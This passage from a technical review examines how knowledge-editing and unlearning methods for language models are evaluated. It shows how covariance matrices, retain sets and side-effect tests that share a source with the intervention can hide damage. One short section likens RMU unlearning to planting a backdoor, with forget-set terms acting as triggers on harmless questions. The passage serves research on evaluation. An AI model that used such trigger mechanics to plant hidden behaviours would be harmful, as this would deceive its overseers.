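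$$\Delta = R\,(K^\top C^{-1} K)^{-1} K^\top C^{-1}$$

MEMIT uses a softer version, in which *C* appears as a penalty and the edits need not fit exactly. AlphaEdit uses a stricter version, which finds the directions where *C* is practically zero and the preserved keys have almost no component, then builds a projection *P* that confines every change to those directions. If *K*<sub>0</sub> holds the preserved keys, then Δ*PK*<sub>0</sub> = 0 for any Δ, so the edits cannot change the matrix's output for those keys. But Suresh and Hariharan point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) that the guarantee covers only the sample of knowledge used to compute *P*, and a key from a Python program may lie well outside that sample.

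### A two-direction example

Suppose keys have only two dimensions. Keys from encyclopaedic text lie mostly along the first, so their covariance matrix is diag(1, 0.01), while keys from code lie mostly along the second, with diag(0.01, 1). An edit must raise the output for the key (1, 1) by 1.

With the encyclopaedic matrix as *C*, the formula gives

$$\Delta = \frac{(1,\ 100)}{101} \approx (0.01,\ 0.99)$$

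Almost all of the change goes in the second direction, where it barely disturbs encyclopaedic text. The expected squared disturbance, Δ*C*Δ<sup>⊤</sup>, is about 0.01 on encyclopaedic text and 0.98 on code. If the formula instead uses an even mixture of the two matrices as *C*, it gives Δ = (0.5, 0.5), and the disturbance is about 0.25 on both encyclopaedic text and code.

| Text used for *C* | Disturbance on encyclopaedic text | Disturbance on code |
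|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic only | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 98% encyclopaedic, 2% code | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Half and half | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three edits succeed equally. A researcher who tested only on Wikipedia would choose the first, which does nearly four times as much harm to code as the edit based on the even mixture. AlphaEdit would do slightly more harm to code than the first edit if its cut-off counted 0.01 as zero, because it would put the whole change in the second direction, where the disturbance would be 1. Adding a little code to the sample, as in the middle row, hardly helps when the two kinds of text use such different directions.

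Real layers have thousands of directions, and different kinds of text share many of them, so we need experiments to find out how much the source of *C* matters in practice.

### Changing the text behind the matrix

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, ran the most direct experiments on this question. They proved that in the closed-form solution above, the reference text affects the weight change only through *C*. They then replaced the Wikipedia matrix with others, keeping the editing methods the same.

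MOIR, the paper's own proposal, computes *C* from text that the model generates. It gives the model one random token from its vocabulary, lets it continue for up to 256 tokens, and repeats this 100,000 times. MOIR supplies the first token because instruction-tuned models otherwise tend to begin in the same few ways. More than half of OLMo-2's samples opened with the marker for an assistant's reply when no random token was supplied. Samples that began with a random token included code in several languages, mathematics, and prose in English and French.

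Because OLMo-2's pretraining data is public, Kwon and colleagues could also build one matrix from the real pretraining mix and another from the Wikipedia portion of Dolma, an open training corpus. The table shows results for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct after 2,000 MEMIT edits. HellaSwag tests choosing sensible sentence endings, HumanEval tests programming, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Text used for *C* | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) | GSM8K (%) |
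|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before editing) | 83.3 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 77.3 |
| Wikipedia, as in ROME and MEMIT | 77.6 | 52.7 | 14.0 | 35.2 |
| Wikipedia portion of Dolma | 76.9 | 55.0 | 23.2 | 37.8 |
| Pretraining mix | 77.4 | 55.2 | 23.8 | 48.5 |
| The model's own text | 77.2 | 54.8 | 26.8 | 48.3 |

On HellaSwag, the four matrices score within a percentage point of each other, and the usual Wikipedia matrix scores highest. On GSM8K, the Wikipedia matrix scores lowest, slightly below the Dolma matrix, and both score more than 10 points below the other two. Replacing the Wikipedia matrix with either of those two preserved about 13 more points on GSM8K, which tests math.

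The three alternative matrices produced weaker edits. On reworded prompts, the model produced about 38 or 39 per cent of the target tokens correctly with these matrices, compared with 44 per cent with the usual one. Weaker edits should do less damage everywhere, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to better coverage of mathematics and code. This could also explain why the usual Wikipedia matrix gave the lowest score on MMLU, even though one might expect it to protect the general knowledge that MMLU tests.

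Kwon and colleagues argue that a fixed corpus cannot match a model's own text, because instruction tuning changes the model after pretraining. These results give that argument little support, since the pretraining mix did about as well as the model's own text on all four tests. The practical case for MOIR is stronger, because most developers of other models don't publish their training data.

### The other Wikipedia sample

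In the Dolma row, a different sample of Wikipedia raised HumanEval from 14.0 to 23.2 per cent, nearly as high as the full pretraining mix did. It helped much less on GSM8K. The HumanEval gain is puzzling, since if the usual matrix harms programming because Wikipedia contains so little code, a different sample of Wikipedia should do the same harm.

Kwon and colleagues take the damage that remains under the Dolma matrix as confirmation that Wikipedia's narrow content causes it, whichever copy of Wikipedia is used. This explanation fits the GSM8K scores but not the HumanEval scores.

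Chance may account for some of the gap. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the edited model solved about 23 of them with the usual matrix and 38 with the Dolma one. That difference is roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive at best. The Dolma matrix also produced weaker edits, and the code score may be more sensitive to the strength of the edit than the mathematics score is.

How the matrices were estimated could matter too. Kwon and colleagues computed the usual matrix from about 54.8 million tokens. For the pretraining mix, they estimated a separate matrix for each component from only 100,000 tokens. If they treated the Dolma baseline the same way, its matrix would be much noisier, particularly in the directions that Wikipedia seldom uses, which are where the editor pushes most of the change.

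The pretraining mix was 95.4 per cent web text and 2.1 per cent code. In the two-direction example, such a small share of code made almost no difference. If the mix did help by covering code and mathematics, much of that coverage probably came from web pages. To test this, someone would have to draw several equal-sized samples from each source and compare the results at the same level of edit success.

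### Where the source made the most difference

The largest effect was in Qwen3-8B. Before editing, it solved 88.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems. After AlphaEdit made 20,000 edits in one batch, the model solved 10.9 per cent with the Wikipedia matrix and 79.9 per cent with the matrix from its own text.

The scoring accepts only answers in a strict format, so, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, the model may still be able to do the arithmetic but no longer follow the format. Either way, it would be useless for the task. General knowledge also declined: the MMLU score fell from 73.0 to 53.5 per cent under the Wikipedia matrix and to 67.7 per cent under the other matrix. The paper's statement that encyclopaedic recall "remains intact" is therefore too strong for this model.

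Many of the edits had also failed by then. With the Wikipedia matrix, the model got only 39 per cent of the target tokens right after 20,000 edits. After 10,000 edits, it got 62 per cent right with Wikipedia and 47 per cent with its own text. A method that makes fewer successful changes will preserve more.

In the other two models, the source hardly mattered under AlphaEdit. After 20,000 edits, OLMo-2 scored 74.5 per cent on GSM8K with Wikipedia and 75.5 with its own text, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.8 and 71.6. The source did matter a good deal under MEMIT. After 2,000 edits, Llama scored 4.0 per cent with Wikipedia and 37.5 with its own text. After 5,000, it scored practically zero with both.

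These results mostly fit the pattern from compression, where calibration text made little difference when the method did little damage. At 5,000 edits, MEMIT did too much damage for either matrix to contain. The AlphaEdit result for OLMo-2 is easy to explain because only a quarter of the target tokens were right after 20,000 edits, and the model had not changed much. The Llama result is harder to explain because about 80 per cent of the target tokens were right after AlphaEdit made 5,000 edits one after another, yet the GSM8K score was 66.4 per cent with Wikipedia and 68.9 per cent with the model's own text.

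### Whether the matrix is needed at all

Kwon and colleagues cite *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) as a formal account of this loss of ability, but that paper covers a different failure. Liu, Si and colleagues edited several facts about one subject together. They found that the model could complete a sentence such as "The CEO of Apple is" with the new answer but often failed when the question was phrased as an instruction.

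Their explanation also involves *C*. Rewording a prompt changes the key slightly, and multiplying by *C*<sup>−1</sup> magnifies any part of that change in a direction that is rare in Wikipedia text. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the resulting shift in the output averaged 26.1, while the edited fact could tolerate only about 23.3. Replacing *C* with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced the shift to 17.4.

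Liu and colleagues then call *C* redundant. They found that the keys of different subjects are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04 in one comparison, so an edit to one subject should barely affect another. Their full method, which uses the identity matrix, scored 63.3 for locality on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A comparable method with the Wikipedia matrix scored 63.8, and the unedited model scored 64.3.

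This is reasonable evidence about unrelated facts after a handful of edits, but not about mathematics or programming, which they didn't test, or about thousands of edits. Even for facts, the argument has exceptions. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and editing a fact about the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11, with or without *C*.

In the two-direction example, the identity matrix gives the same change as the even mixture, with a disturbance of 0.25 on both kinds of text. Removing *C* therefore protects Wikipedia-like text less and may reduce the harm to code. A locality test made of encyclopaedic facts would not show the reduced harm to code.

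### The number of edits

Suresh and Hariharan's June 2026 reproduction of AlphaEdit shows how much damage the number of edits alone can cause. Using the original code, they first repeated the original experiments, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and reproduced the main results. On Llama3-8B, for example, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99 per cent of CounterFact edits. Its score on nearby facts fell from 89.5 to 69.0, much as in the original paper, so even at this scale the projection did not fully protect those facts.

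They then continued to 10,000 edits. The original paper had tested general ability up to 3,000 edits and found it stable, and the reproduction agreed. Beyond about 5,000, Llama3-8B deteriorated on most of the tests:

- On MMLU, its F1 score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that the original study did not use, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.
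- On HellaSwag, also new, it declined gradually.
- On XSTest, which checks that a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, it held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

The figure of 5,000 is only a rough guide, because other models behaved differently. Scores for GPT-J and GPT2-XL fell less, partly because they started lower, while Llama3.2-3B's BoolQ score collapsed within the first few thousand edits.

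Some of the CounterFact results are also odd. After 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer about half the time, which is roughly chance level. By 10,000, GPT-J was back at 98 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this was a real recovery or a fault in the evaluation. They also found that the edited models produced incoherent text, but could not establish how much of this came from the edits rather than the released code. The decline on several separate benchmarks is more convincing than any of these CounterFact scores.

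This study used the same text for the projection throughout, so it provides evidence about scale but not about the text's source. It does show a limit to what the preservation data can do, because Llama3-8B lost nearly all its ability on BoolQ even though BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, the usual source of the matrix.

### Telling scale from source

An experiment can separate the two effects only if it varies both the number of edits and the source of *C*. Kwon and colleagues did this when they applied AlphaEdit to Qwen3-8B one edit after another. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the result with *C* from Wikipedia first, then with *C* from the model's own text. Edit success is the share of target tokens the model gets right, and the score for nearby facts comes from CounterFact's locality test.

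| Edits | Edit success (%) | GSM8K (%) | Nearby facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 87.5 / 87.5 | 88.9 / 84.0 |
| 500 | 98.8 / 99.4 | 85.9 / 86.4 | 81.0 / 67.6 |
| 1,000 | 98.1 / 98.7 | 82.1 / 85.6 | 75.0 / 59.5 |
| 2,000 | 95.6 / 94.7 | 55.4 / 80.6 | 67.9 / 49.8 |
| 5,000 | 81.4 / 85.3 | 0.2 / 56.5 | 57.3 / 36.9 |

Each column shows the effect of the number of edits, and each pair of figures shows the effect of the source. With the model's own text, GSM8K still fell by 31 points between 100 and 5,000 edits, so a better matrix does not eliminate the damage from making many edits. The source made no difference at 100 edits but a 56-point difference at 5,000. Weaker edits can't explain that difference, since edit success was slightly higher with the model's own text.

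The last column shows the opposite pattern, with the Wikipedia matrix preserving more of the nearby facts at every scale. The same was true of OLMo-2 and Llama under sequential AlphaEdit, at all five scales. In some cases, this may be because stronger edits also changed more of the nearby facts. But after 2,000 edits to Llama, edit success was almost the same with Wikipedia (75.7 per cent) as with the model's own text (75.1), while the scores for nearby facts were 74.9 and 65.0.

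The two-direction example predicts this result. CounterFact's facts come from Wikidata, so its locality test measures the kind of knowledge found in Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia matrix protects that knowledge but leaves other abilities less protected. However, when AlphaEdit made its edits to Qwen3 in a single large batch, the gap was small and eventually reversed.

Kwon and colleagues combine edit success, nearby facts and three other measures into one editing score, which makes this loss easy to overlook. A researcher relying on CounterFact's locality test alone would have made the opposite mistake. After 5,000 sequential edits to Qwen3, the Wikipedia matrix scores 20 points higher on that test, although the model edited with it could no longer solve school mathematics problems. Even a quick check of perplexity on several corpora might have shown that something was wrong.

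## Checking an unlearning claim

A retain set specifies which behaviour an unlearning method should preserve, as locality examples or a covariance matrix do for a model editor. It often supplies the side-effect test too. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82 per cent evaluated their models on separate sets of questions about forgotten and retained material. The benchmarks TOFU and WMDP appeared in 31 per cent of the papers. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A model that has unlearned the dangerous parts of those subjects should do badly on these questions.

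### How retain terms work

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L = -L_{CE}(\text{forget}) + \lambda\, L_{CE}(\text{retain})$$

Minimising this loss makes the forget text less probable and the retain text more probable. Because the retain term rewards better prediction, it can produce an adaptation gain as well as protect existing performance. KL-regularised methods replace the retain term with a KL penalty on retain text, which protects performance without rewarding improvement.

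RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works on the model's internal vectors. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{RMU}} = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}_{x^f}\,\|z_\theta^f - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}_{x^r}\,\|z_\theta^r - z_{\text{ref}}^r\|^2$$

Here *z*<sup>*f*</sup> is the model's vector for a piece of forget text at one chosen layer, and *u* is a random direction fixed in advance. The forget term pushes the vector towards *cu*, which carries no information about the subject, so the later layers receive nothing useful. The retain term penalises differences between the model's vectors for retain text and those of a frozen copy of the original model.

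In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) set *c* to 6.5 and the retain weight α<sub>*r*</sub> to 1,200. With that weight, moving the vector for a retain passage by 0.1 adds 1,200 × 0.1², or 12, to the loss. Moving the vector for a harmless passage about vaccines by 5 adds nothing, unless the retain set contains text that the model treats similarly.

### RMU and WikiText

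WikiText is a common retain set for RMU in WMDP experiments, so WikiText perplexity would be a poor test of the resulting models. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the retain set is the test split of WikiText-2. The standard WikiText-2 perplexity test would therefore score those models on the same articles that the retain term used to limit changes to the model.

The 2024 paper that introduced both RMU and WMDP didn't rely on that test. According to Thaker and colleagues, it reported MMLU accuracy close to the unmodified model's and drew its retained questions from MMLU subjects near the target, such as college biology and computer security. Later work on RMU also uses MT-Bench, which scores how well a model follows instructions in conversation. Neither MMLU's exam questions nor MT-Bench shares a source with WikiText, so source overlap is not a good objection to RMU's MMLU results.

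Several later papers also use different datasets for the retain set and the side-effect test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses WikiText as the retain set for WMDP and tests on MMLU. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) take their retain sets from FineFineWeb, a web corpus, and measure loss on WikiText. CIR stops training once WikiText loss has risen by 0.1 per cent, so the small rise reflects a chosen limit rather than a finding. REPO, the detoxification method from Sepahvand and colleagues, is a clear recent case of WikiText being used for both purposes.

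Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) used WikiText as the retain set but measured perplexity on OpenWebText, which comes closer to measuring general damage. After RMU on WMDP, perplexity rose from 7.90 to 8.49 (0.07 nats) in Zephyr-7B and from 13.6 to 16.5 (0.19 nats) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They call the new figures comparable to the originals, which is fair for Zephyr but generous for Llama, where the rise was 21 per cent. Their utility measures don't include WikiText perplexity. A bigger rise on OpenWebText than on WikiText would have suggested how much the retain set was limiting damage on WikiText in particular.

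Doshi and Stickland also tried to remove a much larger subject, all the biology in Wikipedia, using Wikipedia articles on history, physics and philosophy as the retain set. RMU then raised OpenWebText perplexity to 10.3 in Zephyr and 38.6 in Llama. Llama's log-perplexity rose by more than one nat. The larger subject probably accounts for much of this, but retaining other Wikipedia articles did not preserve Llama's predictions on ordinary web pages. Perplexity is the utility measure least affected by checkpoint selection, because they chose their checkpoints partly by the other two, MMLU and MT-Bench.

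### Damage close to the target

General text can also be a weak test because the damage is outside what it measures. Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity on WikiText and on harmless text from the same fields as the WMDP forget set. They also compared accuracy on WMDP with accuracy on three related MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security). In the table, a perplexity ratio of 1.0 means no change, and accuracy losses are relative to the original model.

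| Method | Perplexity ratio, WikiText | Perplexity ratio, related harmless text | Accuracy loss, related MMLU subjects (%) | Accuracy loss, WMDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.0 | about 10² | 27.9 | 48.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 1.0 | about 10⁵ | 49.2 | 53.9 |
| Negative preference optimization | 1.1 | about 10³⁰ | 16.4 | 29.4 |
| DPO | 1.0 | about 10²⁸ | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Gradient ascent | about 10³ | about 10⁷⁰ | 57.4 | 55.1 |

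WikiText perplexity detects the collapse under gradient ascent but barely changes under the other four methods. RMU left it unchanged while multiplying perplexity on harmless biology and cybersecurity text by about 100, an increase in loss of 4.6 nats per token. The damage was concentrated on text unlike most of WikiText, so WikiText perplexity would miss it whether or not WikiText was the retain set.

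The accuracy scores also fail to show some of the damage. DPO's ratio of 10²⁸ means about 64 extra nats of loss per token, whereas guessing at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12. The model had become confidently wrong about harmless scientific prose, yet it lost only 6.6 per cent of its accuracy on the related exam questions. Short multiple-choice questions may not resemble the long documents in the forget set closely enough to trigger the change.

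An overall MMLU score would also hide most of RMU's loss. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if accuracy fell by 28 per cent on three of them and stayed the same on the rest, the average over subjects would fall by only about 1.5 per cent, assuming similar scores beforehand.

Some of the loss may be intended, however. Virology is close to what WMDP is meant to remove, and a model that has lost information about how viruses spread will fail some harmless exam questions. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a related retain set must not contain anything that depends on the deleted information, and that only the people who define the deletion can decide whether it does. The results also vary by model. RMU left hardly any trace in Qwen3-32B, by their measure of how the weights' sensitivity changes.

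### TOFU's combined score

TOFU's Model Utility is the harmonic mean of nine results, three of which come from questions about the retained authors. Methods with a retain term train on those authors, which protects these three results but not the other six, which cover real authors and world facts.

Suppose a model scores 0.8 on all nine before unlearning. A method with a retain term keeps the three retain-set results at 0.8, but the six results for real authors and world facts fall to 0.5. Model Utility is then

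$$\frac{9}{\frac{3}{0.8} + \frac{6}{0.5}} = \frac{9}{15.75} \approx 0.57$$

Without the retain-set results, the harmonic mean would be 0.50. Now suppose another method uses no retain data and all nine results fall to 0.55. Its Model Utility is 0.55, so TOFU ranks it below the method with the retain term, even though it did less damage to the model's knowledge of real authors and the world. The harmonic mean limits this distortion but doesn't remove it, while an ordinary average would widen the gap, giving 0.60 against 0.55. If extra training on the retained authors raised those three results above their old level, to 0.95, the method with the retain term would score 0.59 with the same damage elsewhere.

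Dropping the retained authors from the evaluation would be a mistake, because the model's knowledge of them is most like its knowledge of the deleted authors and may degrade first when nothing protects it. The simplest remedy is to publish the results for the three sets separately. Readers can then compare the protected questions with the unprotected ones, which they can't do with the single score.

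### MUSE's separate splits

Shi, Lee and colleagues, who built MUSE, guarded against the most direct form of sharing by splitting the retained material. Methods with a retain term train on one split, and the utility test uses another. In the news half, each split has 1.6 million tokens of BBC articles. In the Harry Potter half, both splits come from a fan wiki, with 0.2 million tokens for training and 0.5 million for testing.

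The separation means that a method can't raise its score by training on the tested articles. GPT-4 also wrote each question to depend on details from a particular excerpt. Training on an article about a by-election won't reveal who moderated an event described in a different article, so any adaptation gain in factual knowledge should be small.

But the two splits share everything BBC articles have in common, such as their style and usual subjects. A retain term that keeps the model's behaviour stable on one set of articles will tend to keep it stable on the other. Testing on a new split of the same corpus can't show how much of that stability extends to other text.

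In MUSE, the shared source clearly didn't hide all the damage:

| Method | Utility, news | Forgotten news | Utility, Harry Potter | Forgotten Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.2 | 63.9 | 66.9 | 59.4 |
| Retrained model | 55.0 | 33.1 | 74.5 | 28.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With ordinary training on retain text | 27.3 | 31.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| With a KL penalty on retain text | 44.8 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 21.9 |

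The "forgotten" columns give scores on questions about the deleted material, where the target is the retrained model's score. On news, the KL version kept more of its utility partly because it unlearned less, scoring 50.2 on the deleted articles compared with the retrained model's 33.1. That doesn't explain the Harry Potter result, where the KL version scored lower than the retrained model on the deleted material and still kept over three times as much utility as the version with ordinary training, though it lost almost half of the original utility score.

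MUSE describes utility as performance on general tasks, but its utility score comes entirely from questions about the retained corpus. The drop from 55.2 to 44.8 on news is therefore evidence about the model's knowledge of BBC articles. The loss in arithmetic or programming could be larger or smaller, and a few questions on those subjects would help show which.

### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

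These benchmarks test forgotten and retained material in separate questions, but real questions often mention both. Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the benchmark questions to test how much this separation matters.

For WMDP, they took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. The correct answer stayed in place, so the change should not have affected a model that knew it. They also ran the altered questions on the original Zephyr-7B as a control, because language models are sensitive to the wording of multiple-choice questions. Overall accuracy fell by 12 per cent in the original model and 27 per cent in the RMU model. On college biology, it fell by 2 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. Testing with the unaltered questions had therefore missed a real side effect. A version of RMU with additional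 adversarial training did even worse, scoring below random guessing in every category they examined.

Dang and colleagues explain this by comparing unlearning to planting a backdoor in a model. During training, the model learns to associate terms that are frequent in the forget set with the random vector. When one of these terms appears in a harmless question, it disturbs the model's representation of the whole question, much as a trigger phrase activates a backdoor. Using WikiText as the retain set may make this worse. WikiText dates from 2016, before SARS-CoV-2 was identified, so no retain passage could have taught the model to treat that name normally in a harmless context.

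One test combined a TOFU question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten authors handled this well in the example given, inventing an answer about the forgotten author and answering correctly about the retained one. A model unlearned by preference optimization, which teaches it to refuse questions about forgotten authors, tended to refuse both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns forgotten material, also tended to refuse both. Both models had scored well when the retained questions appeared alone. Gradient ascent's scores changed much less, but they were lower to begin with.

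TOFU's forget and retain questions are so easy to tell apart that a keyword filter can nearly pass the benchmark. Thaker and colleagues built one that refuses whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or answer. It blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. On WMDP, ECO's classifier relied on an even less meaningful shortcut. It was trained on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget set, and it learned to recognise the word "college" in a standard introduction that named each question's subject. The classifier's accuracy fell to 37 per cent when Thaker and colleagues removed that introduction.

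Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a benchmark called BLUR. They joined forget and retain questions from four existing benchmarks and measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappeared in the unlearned model's output. The scores below are ROUGE-L recall, where 1 means the whole answer reappeared in order. RWKU is a benchmark for forgetting famous people.

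| Unlearning task | Method | Retain question alone | Joined with a forget question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.311 | 0.142 |
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent with KL | 0.303 | 0.147 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.234 | 0.056 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent with KL | 0.287 | 0.080 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.249 | 0.092 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent with KL | 0.258 | 0.094 |

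The scores fell by half or more in every row. The KL penalty on retain text made almost no difference on the joined questions about Harry Potter and famous people, and only a small difference on WMDP.

These drops probably overstate the harm from unlearning, because the original model's answers also change when questions are joined, and BLUR gives no score for that model on the joined questions. In one of the paper's examples, the original model's answer about Euler's theorem begins quite differently when the question follows one about cloning a virus than when it is asked alone. Some of the overlap would therefore disappear without any unlearning. The swapped-answer experiment is better evidence, since it compares the unlearned model with the original on the same altered questions.

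Hu and colleagues repeated that experiment with terms chosen at random from a list of forget-set keywords. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent, but accuracy changed by less than two points for gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and a method called SCRUB. The weakness seems to be limited to RMU and similar methods. RMU scored higher than gradient ascent on ordinary MMLU questions, at 61.0 against 57.8 per cent, but lower on the altered ones, so a developer's choice between the two methods would have depended on which questions were used.

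### Which retained questions suffer most

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) found that sentence structure can matter more than related subject matter in determining which retained knowledge is damaged. They studied the removal of knowledge about particular entities and compared the effect on several groups of retained questions. Those with a similar grammatical structure to the forget questions were the worst affected. If a model has to forget where one novelist was born, for instance, "Where was Mozart born?" could be at greater risk than a differently worded question about the same novelist's publisher.

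A test set with no questions in the same form as the forget questions could therefore miss the worst of the damage. WikiText may miss it, since encyclopaedia articles consist mostly of statements. TOFU's questions about retained authors follow the same patterns as those about the forgotten authors, so they would make a sensitive test if the methods didn't also train on them.

Chang and Lee also found that using these similar questions as retain data protected them and gave equal or better results on the other groups. The benefits of a retain set can therefore extend beyond the data it contains, and a high score on protected questions may reflect some real preservation elsewhere. The amount has to be measured. Chang and Lee's findings also concern entities, not whole subjects such as biosecurity.

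### When the forget set and the removal test share a source

Shared data can also make removal look more complete than it was. Dang and colleagues note that WMDP's biology forget set includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions. A low score after unlearning shows that the model can no longer use what it learned from those papers, but is weaker evidence that it has lost dangerous knowledge from other papers. If the same evaluation measures side effects on text from the retain set's source, it will overstate the removal and understate the damage.

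The CIR paper's forget set is more closely connected to WMDP, since it consists of three simple sentences generated from each WMDP question. This suits one of the paper's aims, to find out whether retraining on 80 per cent of the material brings back the other 20 per cent. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, split the WMDP questions themselves, using 80 per cent to design and carry out the intervention and the other 20 per cent to test removal. Like MUSE's separate retain splits, this prevents the method from training on the test questions, but both sets still come from the same source.

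### What a good retain-set score supports

A retain set exists to protect performance on the data it contains, so testing on that data can be appropriate. In the formal definition of unlearning, the retain set is all the training data except the forget set, and performance on it is what a developer wants to preserve. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on the records of 200 clients and must delete the records of two. It still has the other 198 clients' records and cares about the model's answers on them, so it should use them both as retain data and for testing. A good result would support the claim that the model still answers questions about the remaining clients, provided that the test includes questions the method did not train on.

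The company couldn't conclude from this that the model still writes good emails or translates contracts, because those abilities came from pretraining and no client record tests them. The WMDP experiments have the same problem on a larger scale, because WikiText has to stand in for everything the model learned in pretraining apart from the hazardous material. If RMU leaves WikiText perplexity unchanged, that is evidence about encyclopaedic prose, and possibly about other text the model represents similarly.

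*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) uses WikiText as its WMDP retain set because WikiText's content is presumably unrelated to the forget set. This is a sensible way to keep the forget and retain terms from conflicting. But Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU did the most damage on harmless text about related subjects, where an unrelated retain set is likely to give the least protection.

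## Running controls and choosing independent tests

Tracing the data can show that an intervention and a side-effect test share a source, but measuring how much the sharing changed the result takes an experiment. Three controls are available, and they differ mainly in how much new training they need. Testing the finished model on a corpus that the intervention never touched needs none. A sham intervention needs another training run. Swapping the preservation data needs at least one more run for each new source, and usually several.

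### Testing on an untouched corpus

The corpus has to be absent from all the data used in the intervention, not just the training text. The researcher measures the loss of the original and changed models on this corpus and reports the difference.

Whether a dataset is independent depends on the intervention. WikiText was a poor test for REPO, but Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) had good reason to use it in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They edited OLMo-7B to stop it from reproducing particular passages, all from the books and web pages in its training corpus. The edits used no preservation text, so there was no obvious reason they would preserve performance on WikiText-103 more than on other text. Hakimi and colleagues also tested other contexts where the correct next word was one an edit had suppressed. This test is useful because an edit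 that stops a model from ending one sentence with "fortune" could make the word less likely everywhere.

Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 nats on WikiText and by 0.10 on forum posts, as in the earlier worked example. Source overlap may have hidden 0.08 nats of damage on WikiText, or the intervention may do more harm to informal writing. This control can't show which explanation is right. A developer whose users write forum posts can ignore the question, because the loss on those posts rises by 0.10 nats either way. Someone who wants to know how far to trust other WikiText results needs one of the more demanding controls.

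### Running a sham intervention

For gradient difference, a sham intervention would train on the retain set for the same number of steps but drop the gradient ascent on the forget set.

In the worked example, a sham would lower the WikiText loss by 0.08 nats (the adaptation gain), while the full intervention raises it by 0.02. The difference of 0.10 is the damage from the part of the intervention aimed at the target, and it matches the result on the forum posts, where the sham changes nothing. A sham can therefore make it possible to measure general damage even when the test shares a source with the intervention. The subtraction assumes that the adaptation gain and the damage are additive. If gradient ascent keeps the model from adapting to WikiText as well as it did in the sham, the subtraction will overstate the damage.

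Shams are much less useful for measuring protection, because a sham does little damage for the preservation data to prevent. *RA2* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an unlearning method designed to move the model's internal states for forget text towards nearby states for retain text. A separate retain term penalises any departure from the original model on WikiText. When the method was run on Zephyr-7B with the attraction switched off, which amounts to a sham, accuracy rose slightly from the original model's, from 63.7 to 64.7 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and from 58.1 to 58.9 per cent on MMLU.

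The retain term and its gradient are both zero when the model is identical to the original, so training on that term alone should hardly change the weights. The small differences in the scores probably come from weight decay or from the evaluation. The run therefore doesn't show whether training on WikiText does harm, or what the retain term does once another term moves the model away from the original.

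The same problem affects any method whose preservation data only penalise change, including RMU and REPO. Sham controls work better when the retained part of the loss rewards predicting text. REPO's cross-entropy baseline trained only on the harmless texts, so it was a partial sham of this kind, though it also used a different loss.

### Swapping the preservation data

The most direct way to measure protection is to run the intervention with different preservation data and test every version on every corpus. The table shows an invented example in which one version of the model used Wikipedia as preservation data, the other used web text, and everything else was the same.

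| Preservation data | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, web text | Rise in loss, Wikipedia (nats) | Rise in loss, web text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the intervention) | 20.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| Wikipedia | 20.6 | 28.5 | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| Web text | 21.9 | 26.3 | 0.091 | 0.051 |

The model's perplexity rose by 3 per cent on Wikipedia and by 14 per cent on web text, so a paper that used Wikipedia for both the intervention and the side-effect test would report only the smaller increase.

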